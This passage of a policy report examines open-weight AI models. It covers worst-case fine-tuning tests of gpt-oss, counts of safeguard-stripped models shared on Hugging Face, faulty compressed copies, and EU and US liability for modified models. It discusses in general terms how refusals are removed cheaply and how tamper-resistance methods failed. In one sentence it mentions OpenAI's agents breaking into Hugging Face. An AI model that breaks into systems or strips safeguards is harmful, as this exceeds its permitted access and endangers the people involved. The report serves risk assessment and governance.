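In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It was generally the most capable of the open models, but usually by a small margin. In tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the DeepSeek model with a browser.

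The training made little difference in cybersecurity. The original model had not refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools. The fine-tuned model scored below o3 on every test. In simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High level in either subject, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

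The comparison with other open models was probably biased against gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other models or give all of them the same tools, so those models could have done better than their scores suggest. The added risk from gpt-oss may therefore have been smaller than it appeared.

Casper and colleagues (2026) knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

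### The limits of worst-case tests

A failed attack doesn't show that a model would resist other attacks. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks give only a lower bound on what their models could do in the worst case, and that different attacks would probably recover more. Wallace and colleagues' tests were also limited. They used small training sets and simple tools, and did not try reintroducing the filtered-out documents through further pretraining. TAR and SEAM both resisted the fine-tuning they were designed to withstand, but later failed against other kinds of attack.

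A worst-case result also goes out of date, even though the model's weights never change. Unlike a finding of bias, a finding that nobody can make the model dangerous depends on attackers' data, software and methods, which improve over time.

Comparisons with rival models also become less informative over time, because the baseline rises with each release. If ten successive releases are each 3 points more capable than the best open model before them, the total increase is 30 points, even though each developer called its own difference small. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem and advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well.

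Concordia AI and Z.AI (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, give a partial reply. Concordia AI is an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI develops the GLM family of open-weight models, so it helped write guidance for releases like its own. They argue that ordinary question-and-answer tests reveal even less about the worst case, whereas attacking the weights provides "tighter upper bounds" on what someone could extract. Such attacks can't strictly provide an upper bound, because a better attack may always exist. But the practical argument is sound, since a developer that has spent a million dollars trying to misuse its model knows more about the danger than one that has only counted refusals.

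To deal with attacks the testers did not think of, Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend testing many kinds of modification besides fine-tuning, including steering, merging and compression. They also recommend that developers report more uncertainty about the remaining risk than they would for a closed model, and treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability. To keep results current, developers should repeat the affected tests whenever the training, design, tools or form of release changes materially.

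Repeated testing is most useful before the weights are public, when a bad result can still stop the release. Z.AI, for example, released GLM-5.3 gradually. Selected security partners evaluated it first under controlled conditions, broader access followed, and the company published the weights only after the safety evaluations. Once the weights are public, new tests can only warn people and inform the next release, but outsiders with enough computing power can run them without the developer's permission whenever a new method of attack appears.

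## Counts of modified models in circulation

Experiments can show how hard it is to remove a model's safeguards, but not how many people do it. To find out, researchers count the modified models that people share in public. They mostly search Hugging Face, the largest public host of AI models, where each upload has its own page, called a repository.

### How researchers make a count

No official label marks a model whose safeguards someone has removed. For 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), published in September, researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that such models often have in their names or descriptions, some of them in Chinese and Japanese. They also collected everything from 15 accounts already known for producing such models. This gave them 17,727 candidates from January 2024 to early March 2026, which GPT-5 then sorted:

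| Category | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original models with safeguards removed | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of such models | 8,164 |
| Merges with other models | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |
| False positives | 5,367 |

"Original" here means the first upload of a modified version, not the developer's own release.

The search misses private repositories, other hosting sites, and models whose uploaders don't advertise the change. It can also count the same model more than once, because it counts repositories rather than distinct sets of weights. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) traced the weights of one compressed model to four public uploads, three of them under unrelated names.

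GPT-5 sorted the candidates only once, and nobody compared its decisions with human judgements, so its error rate is unknown. The researchers also didn't test how the models answer. In an earlier study they cite, which covered 8,608 such models (Sokhansanj, 2025), the models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. Some models in the count may therefore still refuse fairly often.

A second, independent search would help estimate how many models the first one missed. Suppose one search finds 8,000 models, another finds 6,000, and 4,000 appear in both. The first search found two thirds of the models in the second, so if it found the same share of all models, the total is about 12,000. But two keyword searches would tend to miss the same unadvertised models, which would make the estimate too low.

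### Growth after automation

Removing a model's safeguards used to require some technical knowledge, but in November 2025 people began using a new program that automates the work. Producers published about 89 original modified models a month in the 22 months before then and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of accounts that had produced at least one rose from about 640 to more than 1,055.

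The program probably explains much, but not all, of this increase. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held throughout the four and a half months, other methods still produced about 155 a month, well above the earlier average. Output may already have been growing, which a 22-month average would hide. The program's users may also label their models in ways that make them easier to find by keyword search.

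### Why deleting the original may not remove the model

10a Labs argues that models without safeguards persist because other people copy them. After a producer uploads an original to Hugging Face, other people compress it to run on ordinary computers and publish the result under their own accounts. Some of them have partly automated the process and take requests. The copies can then spread to other online libraries, where application developers find them. Each copy is a complete model, so it still works if Hugging Face deletes the original.

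Each original has 2.4 compressed copies on average, but the copies are unevenly distributed. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, or more than nine each, while the remaining originals average fewer than two. The overall average doesn't show how many models would still be available as copies if the originals were deleted. If 100 originals have 240 copies, each might have two or three, or ten might have 24 each and the other 90 none.

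Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so the supply may be less durable than one would expect from the number of copies. One of the three had published 936 copies, or 11% of the total, and its profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers collected their data. They write that these models persist elsewhere but don't report how many. One could test durability directly by listing originals that have since disappeared and checking how many still have a working copy, though this would miss copies on people's own computers.

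### Applications built on these models

The researchers also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend a model without safeguards. They classified 411 of these (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

Their definition of malicious includes applications for hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that exploits the lack of safeguards, which could be a broad category. The 1,643 applications included 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators. Even if all of those were malicious, at least 145 of the 411 malicious applications were of other kinds. Many security tools also have legitimate uses, since companies pay testers to attack their systems.

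The 25% figure covers only the applications that the search found, not modified models in general or their users. Most of these applications seem to have small audiences. GitHub users give stars to projects they like, and the applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of about seven each.

The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth accelerated in mid-2025, before the automated program appeared, as ready-to-run models became easier to install. One family of models appears in 30% of the applications, largely because a popular library offers it by default. A single copy offered by default may therefore matter more than hundreds of uploads that nobody installs.

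### The share of all modified models

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face on February 28, 2026, just before the 10a Labs data ends. The 12,360 relevant repositories in the 10a Labs data would be about 0.5% of this total. But the total also includes image and speech models and developers' own releases, so this percentage is a poor measure of how often people who modify a language model remove its safeguards.

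A comparison within one family is more informative. About 3,750 of the 12,360 repositories of models without safeguards derive from Alibaba's Qwen models. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, or more than 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. Models without safeguards were therefore about 3% of the narrower count and 2% of the broader one. Even if the search missed two thirds of them, they would be only about 10% of the narrower count.

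The number of model repositories is growing quickly. There were more than 300,000 in August 2023 (*Moderating Model Marketplaces*, 2023). By December 2026 there were more than three million, including over 170,000 Qwen derivatives, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news article about Hugging Face's latest report. An earlier Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, put the growth in Qwen derivatives at 180 to 210 a day.

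The total is harder to break down by type of modification. Hugging Face has no single official label for compressed models, so Wu and colleagues searched names and tags for typical terms and excluded words such as "unquantized". They studied 66,909 fairly large models that were at least six months old and had at least two likes. Compressed models made up 14.7% of the most-liked 10% and 31.1% of the least-liked 80%.

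*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined the most downloaded models of each week since 2020. In 2025, compressed models accounted for 12.2% of these downloads, models fine-tuned with adapters or similar methods for 8.8%, and merged models for 1.3%. These categories can overlap.

### Missing and mistaken records

A repository has a field for naming the model an upload derives from, but according to *modelDNA* (2026), the field is optional and nobody verifies it. The paper cites a study by Horwitz and colleagues in which more than 60% of models had no documented parent. Some of these may be new models, while others are modified versions whose uploaders left the field blank, so the records can't show what share of models are fine-tuned versions.

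Hugging Face doesn't enforce a standard format for model cards, the descriptions that accompany models. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) points out that a card may omit the training data or the fine-tuning method. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced the family trees of 1.86 million models and found that as models are repeatedly modified, their cards tend to become shorter and rely more on templates, while their licences change.

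Even the developers of popular models now disclose their training data less often. In 2022, models with disclosed and available training data accounted for 79.3% of the downloads that Longpre and colleagues examined, but by 2025 their share had fallen to about 39%. Safety testing is harder to track. Wu and colleagues recorded 31 features of each repository, including whether it reported performance results, but none concerned safety tests. Someone who downloads a modified model may therefore have no way to know whether anyone tested its safety after the last change.

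When a model's history is undocumented, outsiders can sometimes reconstruct it from the weights, because fine-tuning, merging and compression usually leave traces of the parent model. In September 2024, for example, the makers of Reflection-70B promoted it as a breakthrough in fine-tuning, but other people compared its weights with those of existing models and found that the claims didn't hold up. *modelDNA*, a tool for such comparisons, is designed on the principle that a false accusation is worse than a missed relationship.

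Adapters are particularly easy to misuse because each one needs the right base model. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) checked 80 randomly chosen public adapters from two model families against the base models it had specified for them, and only six passed. Of the adapters that would load, 66% had a different base model, though many of these would presumably work with the right one. Another 18% had values so close to zero that they would hardly change the model.

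### Compressed copies that don't work

A compressed copy can be useless even when its records are correct. In August 2026, Patodiya tested 305 compressed and uncompressed files from the official library of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. The files came from 15 model families that can write code. Patodiya first tested each file on 15 easy programming tasks, then used a full set of 164 tasks to test the files that did very badly even though less compressed versions of the same model did well.

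Seven files (2.3%) solved at most six of the 164 tasks, and six of the seven solved none. They still produced text at normal speed, so a user might not notice the problem at once. One file's output explained how to measure the length of a piece of text and started a function to do it, but left out the function's body. All seven were among the 48 files that were heavily compressed versions of small models.

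Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the developers' original weights and got exactly the same compressed weights, so the compression method had caused the failures, not file corruption. The method skipped calibration, which uses sample text to find where rounding errors would do the most damage. With calibration, one model went from solving no tasks to solving between 106 and 113. But the same method without calibration had worked on a smaller model from the same family, so knowing the method isn't enough to predict which copies will fail.

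The 2.3% probably underestimates how many files are faulty. It excludes files that had only become worse, and one group of models that did badly at every level of compression. The test also covered only programming. The figure can't be applied directly to the 8,164 compressed copies that 10a Labs counted, because different people made those and may use different methods. Some of those copies may also behave differently from their originals without being broken, as Perplexity's compressed version of R1 1776 did when it began refusing political questions again.

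Patodiya found no record that the registries test their files before publishing them. The initial test takes about 30 seconds per file on one consumer graphics processor, but the library still offered the five rebuilt files unchanged in October.

### Uploads, use and harm

Very few uploads attract many users. In the summer of 2026, 85.6% of Hugging Face's models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news article from 华尔街见闻. In March, Hugging Face reported that only about half of models had fewer than 200 downloads. The summer figure implies that about 426,000 models had reached 200 downloads, less than half the number implied by the March figure. Lifetime downloads can't fall, so the two reports probably counted them differently.

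Downloads are also an uncertain measure of use. Longpre and colleagues note that automated software repeatedly downloads some old models without really using them, so they counted at most one download per user per day and, for some analyses, excluded models more than a year old. But downloads can also understate use, because one download can serve a whole company and people can share the file.

Most available evidence suggests that people usually modify models for ordinary reasons, such as to run them on cheaper hardware or adapt them to a particular task. The chip makers Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 new model repositories in the first seven months of 2026, many optimised for their own chips. Most American open models with more than 100 billion weights were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese ones. Three organisations that mainly repackage models accounted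 for over 22% of recent downloads in the data from Longpre and colleagues.

Developers leave much of the work of compressing their models to others. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the summer report, Qwen's own team had published only 54 of the 28,531 versions of its models in one common compressed format. Accounts that compress every popular model will also copy some without safeguards. One of the three largest copiers in the 10a Labs study had published more than 26,000 models, of which a small share lacked safeguards.

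People can also have good reasons to avoid a model's refusals. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack code with leading closed models, but the models refused. The AI Wire reports that the staff finished the work by running a compressed copy of the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

None of these counts includes models that people modify and keep to themselves. Many companies adapt a model for internal use and have no reason to publish it. Someone planning a serious crime has a reason not to, since publishing the model could attract attention. The number of people using modified models to cause harm could therefore rise without changing the public counts, and the counts could triple just because hobbyists share more of their work.

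## Legal texts: who answers for a modified model

When a modified model harms someone, several people or companies may have contributed. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that refuses to recommend doses of dangerous medicines. A hobbyist fine-tunes a copy to stop refusing and uploads it to a hosting site. A small firm builds that copy into a health app, and a user who follows the app's advice ends up in hospital.

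| Party | What they probably know | What they can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | How the original behaves, but not what became of the copies | Its next release |
| Hobbyist | That the refusals are gone, but perhaps not how this affects medical answers | Their own upload |
| Hosting site | What the model's page discloses | Its own listing, by removing it |
| App company | Whatever it tests | The app, with a filter or another model |
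| User | The answer on the screen | Nothing |

The app company is in the best position to prevent the injury, because it knows what the app is for and can test and change it. If the user had downloaded the hobbyist's copy directly, nobody would have been in that position. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats responsibility for harmful modifications after release as an open question.

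### The one-third rule

The EU AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops it and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Most must also keep technical documentation, and providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must assess and reduce that risk.

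The Act does not specify when someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider. The European Commission (2025) addressed this in guidelines. In its view, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the modification must use more than one third of the computing that went into training the original:

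computing for the modification > (computing for the original training) / 3

For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the threshold is 10²⁴. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so fine-tuning 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes about

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

This is about 240,000 times less than the threshold. To reach it, the hobbyist would need about 2.4 trillion tokens.

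A modifier who does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it uses a fixed threshold: a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it does not. The model in the example is below the 10²⁵ operations above which the Act presumes systemic risk, so its fixed threshold would normally be about 3.3 × 10²². That is a thirtieth of the true threshold, but still about 8,000 times the compute the hobbyist used.

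A modifier who becomes a provider must document only the change and the data used for it. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the safety duties. A host does not become the provider of a model that someone else uploads. A hobbyist may fall outside these rules, however much computing they use, because the Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

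### Cheap changes with large effects

The amount of computing measures how much training someone did, but not what the training changed. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that removing safeguards takes so little computing that it falls below any threshold for a significant modification. Gomes cites an experiment in which fine-tuning a model on ten examples was enough to compromise its safety training, at a cost of less than $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

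The largest fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used only 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. Steering, merging and the simple attacks that defeated SEAM use no further training.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the threshold is high so that most developers can build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden. The guidelines add that a relative threshold treats large and small models equally, because training a larger model on the same dataset takes more computing. A modification above the threshold also probably used a lot of new data, which matters for copyright. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold, and says it may change its approach as the technology develops.

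These are good reasons to limit paperwork, since fully documenting every compressed or adapted copy would achieve little, but they are weaker reasons to use the amount of computing to decide who must check that a modified model is safe.

Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. The Commission's 2025 draft used a fixed figure of about 3 × 10²¹ operations, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The hobbyist would have fallen below that threshold too, by a factor of about 700. A threshold low enough to include the hobbyist would also include almost everyone who fine-tunes a model of the same size, even someone restoring its safeguards.

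The one-third figure in the guidelines is only indicative, so the Commission could argue that removing a safeguard against biological weapons significantly changes systemic risk, however little computing it takes. But its FAQ presents the figure as the specific condition for becoming a provider. Neither the guidelines nor the FAQ is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

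The original provider may remain responsible for smaller changes. The Commission reasons that this provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will alter systemic risk, which suggests that it should consider those below it. Publishing the weights does not exempt the provider from this duty. But the duty applies only to models with systemic risk, and the model in the example would normally not be one. Under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, neither the original developer nor the hobbyist would have to test whether the modified copy was safe.

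The Commission can now fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### The 2026 ban on undressing tools

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act appear to leave the one-third rule unchanged. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists the main changes, and none concerns people who modify general-purpose models. The European Commission published the guidelines containing the rule on July 18, 2025, although Mayer Brown dates them to 2026.

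The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), however, introduced a ban that applies regardless of how much computing went into training a system. It covers certain AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Anyone who puts a system on the market for this purpose breaks the ban. If a system has another purpose but can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images, its provider must take reasonable precautions. Providers had until December 2 to comply.

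Under the regulation's introductory text, these precautions should cover foreseeable ways around a provider's safeguards that need no "significant technical modification". A provider would therefore have to deal with well-known prompting tricks, but probably not with extensive retraining of the model. It is less clear whether the precautions should cover adapters trained by somebody else, which a user can load with little effort but which can change the model's behaviour a great deal.

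### Product liability

The European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets injured people claim compensation, which the AI Act's duties do not themselves provide. Claimants must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but they need not prove that anyone was careless. The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. According to Product Law Perspective (2026), it will apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and to older ones that a later substantial modification brings within its scope.

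Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can be liable as a manufacturer, as the law firm Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025) explains. A software update can count as a substantial modification, and DataGuidance notes that the law then treats the modified product as newly supplied.

Where product-safety rules set no test of their own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also changes the hazard or increases the risk. The amount of computing used does not matter. Removing a model's refusals could well meet this test. But a developer that runs worst-case tests before release has foreseen that change. On a literal reading, the modification might then not be substantial, so the developer's testing could help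 the modifier avoid liability. Courts have not yet had to decide this.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, and uploading such software to an open repository does not by itself bring it within the rules, so the hobbyist is probably exempt. A manufacturer that builds free software into a commercial product is liable if that software is defective. The user in hospital can therefore claim from the app company even though the hobbyist introduced the fault, which gives the company a reason to test the models it downloads.

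If the user had run the hobbyist's copy at home, they might have nobody to claim against. The developer could argue that the version it released was safe at the time. Goodwin notes that online platforms selling a product can sometimes be liable if no responsible business in the EU can be identified, but a site that offers free downloads may not meet the conditions.

Releasing a model for free does not by itself exempt the developer, because the directive covers free products supplied as part of a commercial activity. That might include publishing weights to attract customers to a paid service. The directive also treats a product as within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. It is unclear whether this applies to downloaded models, which the developer cannot update itself.

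The directive does not cover some of the harms that auditors look for. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not trigger liability on their own. A job applicant rejected by a biased hiring model would have to rely on other laws, regardless of who had modified the model.

### American law and pending bills

The United States has no general federal statute assigning responsibility for modified models. Injured people mainly rely on state product liability law, and courts are still deciding when AI software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed.

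Older machinery cases suggest how courts might treat a removed safeguard. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design after a substantial alteration, despite evidence that it knew about the alteration. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn users about the danger of removing a guard. Courts in some other states give more weight to whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the change. Developers of open-weight models know that people remove refusals, so their liability could vary from state to state.

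California's SB 53 applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, counting any later fine-tuning they do themselves. The hobbyist would fall below this threshold by a factor of more than 20 million. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm from modified versions too. A modified version would have counted as a new model only if the modifier used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The original developer's duty would therefore have covered cheaper modifications.

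The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would let courts treat a business that deploys an AI system and substantially modifies it as its developer. This would cover an app company that made the change itself, but not necessarily one that downloaded an already modified model. The FRONTIER Act's power to block dangerous models would come too late for weights people already have.

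### What licences forbid

Many open-weight models carry an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence. Both allow anyone to modify the model for any purpose, so removing its refusals does not breach either licence. Meta's terms for Llama 3.2 are stricter. The use policy forbids intentionally removing safety measures, and the licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain separate permission.

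Licence terms also affect a developer's duties under the AI Act. Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk do not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. The Commission does not regard a licence as free and open-source if it limits the number of users or forbids commercial use. It accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that threaten public safety or fundamental rights, so a developer can include these and keep the exemption.

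A developer's rules are difficult to enforce once a model's weights are public. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on one of Meta's Llama models. Meta said this broke its rules, but it had few ways to stop the researchers. Developers have had more success against unauthorised distribution. In March 2023, Meta used a copyright notice to make GitHub take down a program for downloading leaked weights of the first LLaMA model. There is no well-known case of a developer suing someone for removing a model's refusals.

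Copyright also may not protect weights, since a training algorithm produces them. If it does not, a licence may work only as a contract, which might not bind someone who gets the file from a third party. Use restrictions do not reliably carry over when people upload modified versions, according to the risk management framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI. The app company might therefore never see the original terms.

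### What hosting sites remove

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is generally not liable for illegal material it does not know about, but it must act once it knows. A model that does not refuse requests is not necessarily illegal, and thousands of such models remain on Hugging Face.

Hosts are more willing to remove models associated with a specific abuse. In 2022, Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a notoriously abusive forum. In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. A ban by one host can have little effect if another host accepts the same files.

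In the United States, the Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, but it doesn't cover the models that produce them. The new EU ban could give hosts a stronger reason to remove those models, because it makes it illegal to market a system to produce such images.

### Should developers answer for foreseeable changes?

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that developers should not publish the weights of the most capable models. Their reasons include the developer's loss of control over the copies and the cost of removing safety training, which they put at only a few hundred dollars.

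The same facts support making developers liable for foreseeable changes. The developer alone decides whether to publish, and before publishing it can filter the training data and test the worst case. A hobbyist who modifies the model may be anonymous and unable to pay compensation. If the developer bears none of the cost of harm, it has less reason to pay for precautions.

This argument is weak in the case of the health app. The developer's refusals worked, and the developer probably didn't know the app existed. Making the developer pay could also reduce the app company's incentive to test. The argument is much stronger if a user of the modified model causes mass casualties. The victims never chose to use the model, and neither the user nor the hobbyist could compensate them. Since nobody can recall published weights, the decision to publish was the best opportunity to prevent the harm.

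Opponents of developer liability can reply that foreseeability places almost no limit on liability, since every developer can foresee that someone will remove a model's refusals. A company that had to pay for anything strangers did with its weights might stop publishing them, and universities and non-profits would be even less able to bear the risk. Outside researchers would then lose the access that let Karvonen and Marks correct biased hiring models.

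Gomes argues that restricting open weights could also drive people towards unmonitored tools or foreign providers, moving the risk there. Many countries depend on models they can download. According to research Gomes cites, only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips used for AI. Gomes adds that fine-tuning can remove safeguards from closed models too, if the company sells fine-tuning access. Toh and Jain reply that a company hosting a model can detect such an attack and cut off the customer.

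Nobody has tested the prediction that liability would end open release, and the outcome would depend on the form of liability. Toh and Jain would keep less capable models open and give approved researchers controlled access to the rest. Much of the research on open models would still be possible then, because it uses fairly small models, as *Deep Ignorance* does, but outsiders would again need permission to study the models that matter most.

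A narrower rule would make developers liable only if they failed to take reasonable precautions against known, inexpensive modifications. The EU's ban on undressing tools already resembles such a rule. No known method makes refusals survive tampering, so the rule could not require that, but it could require developers to run a worst-case test, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, and to withhold the weights if the model proves too dangerous.

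Under this rule, someone injured by a modified copy might have nobody to claim compensation from if the developer had taken every reasonable precaution. The EU directive allows countries to use national compensation schemes for victims who cannot recover their losses, but does not require them to create one.
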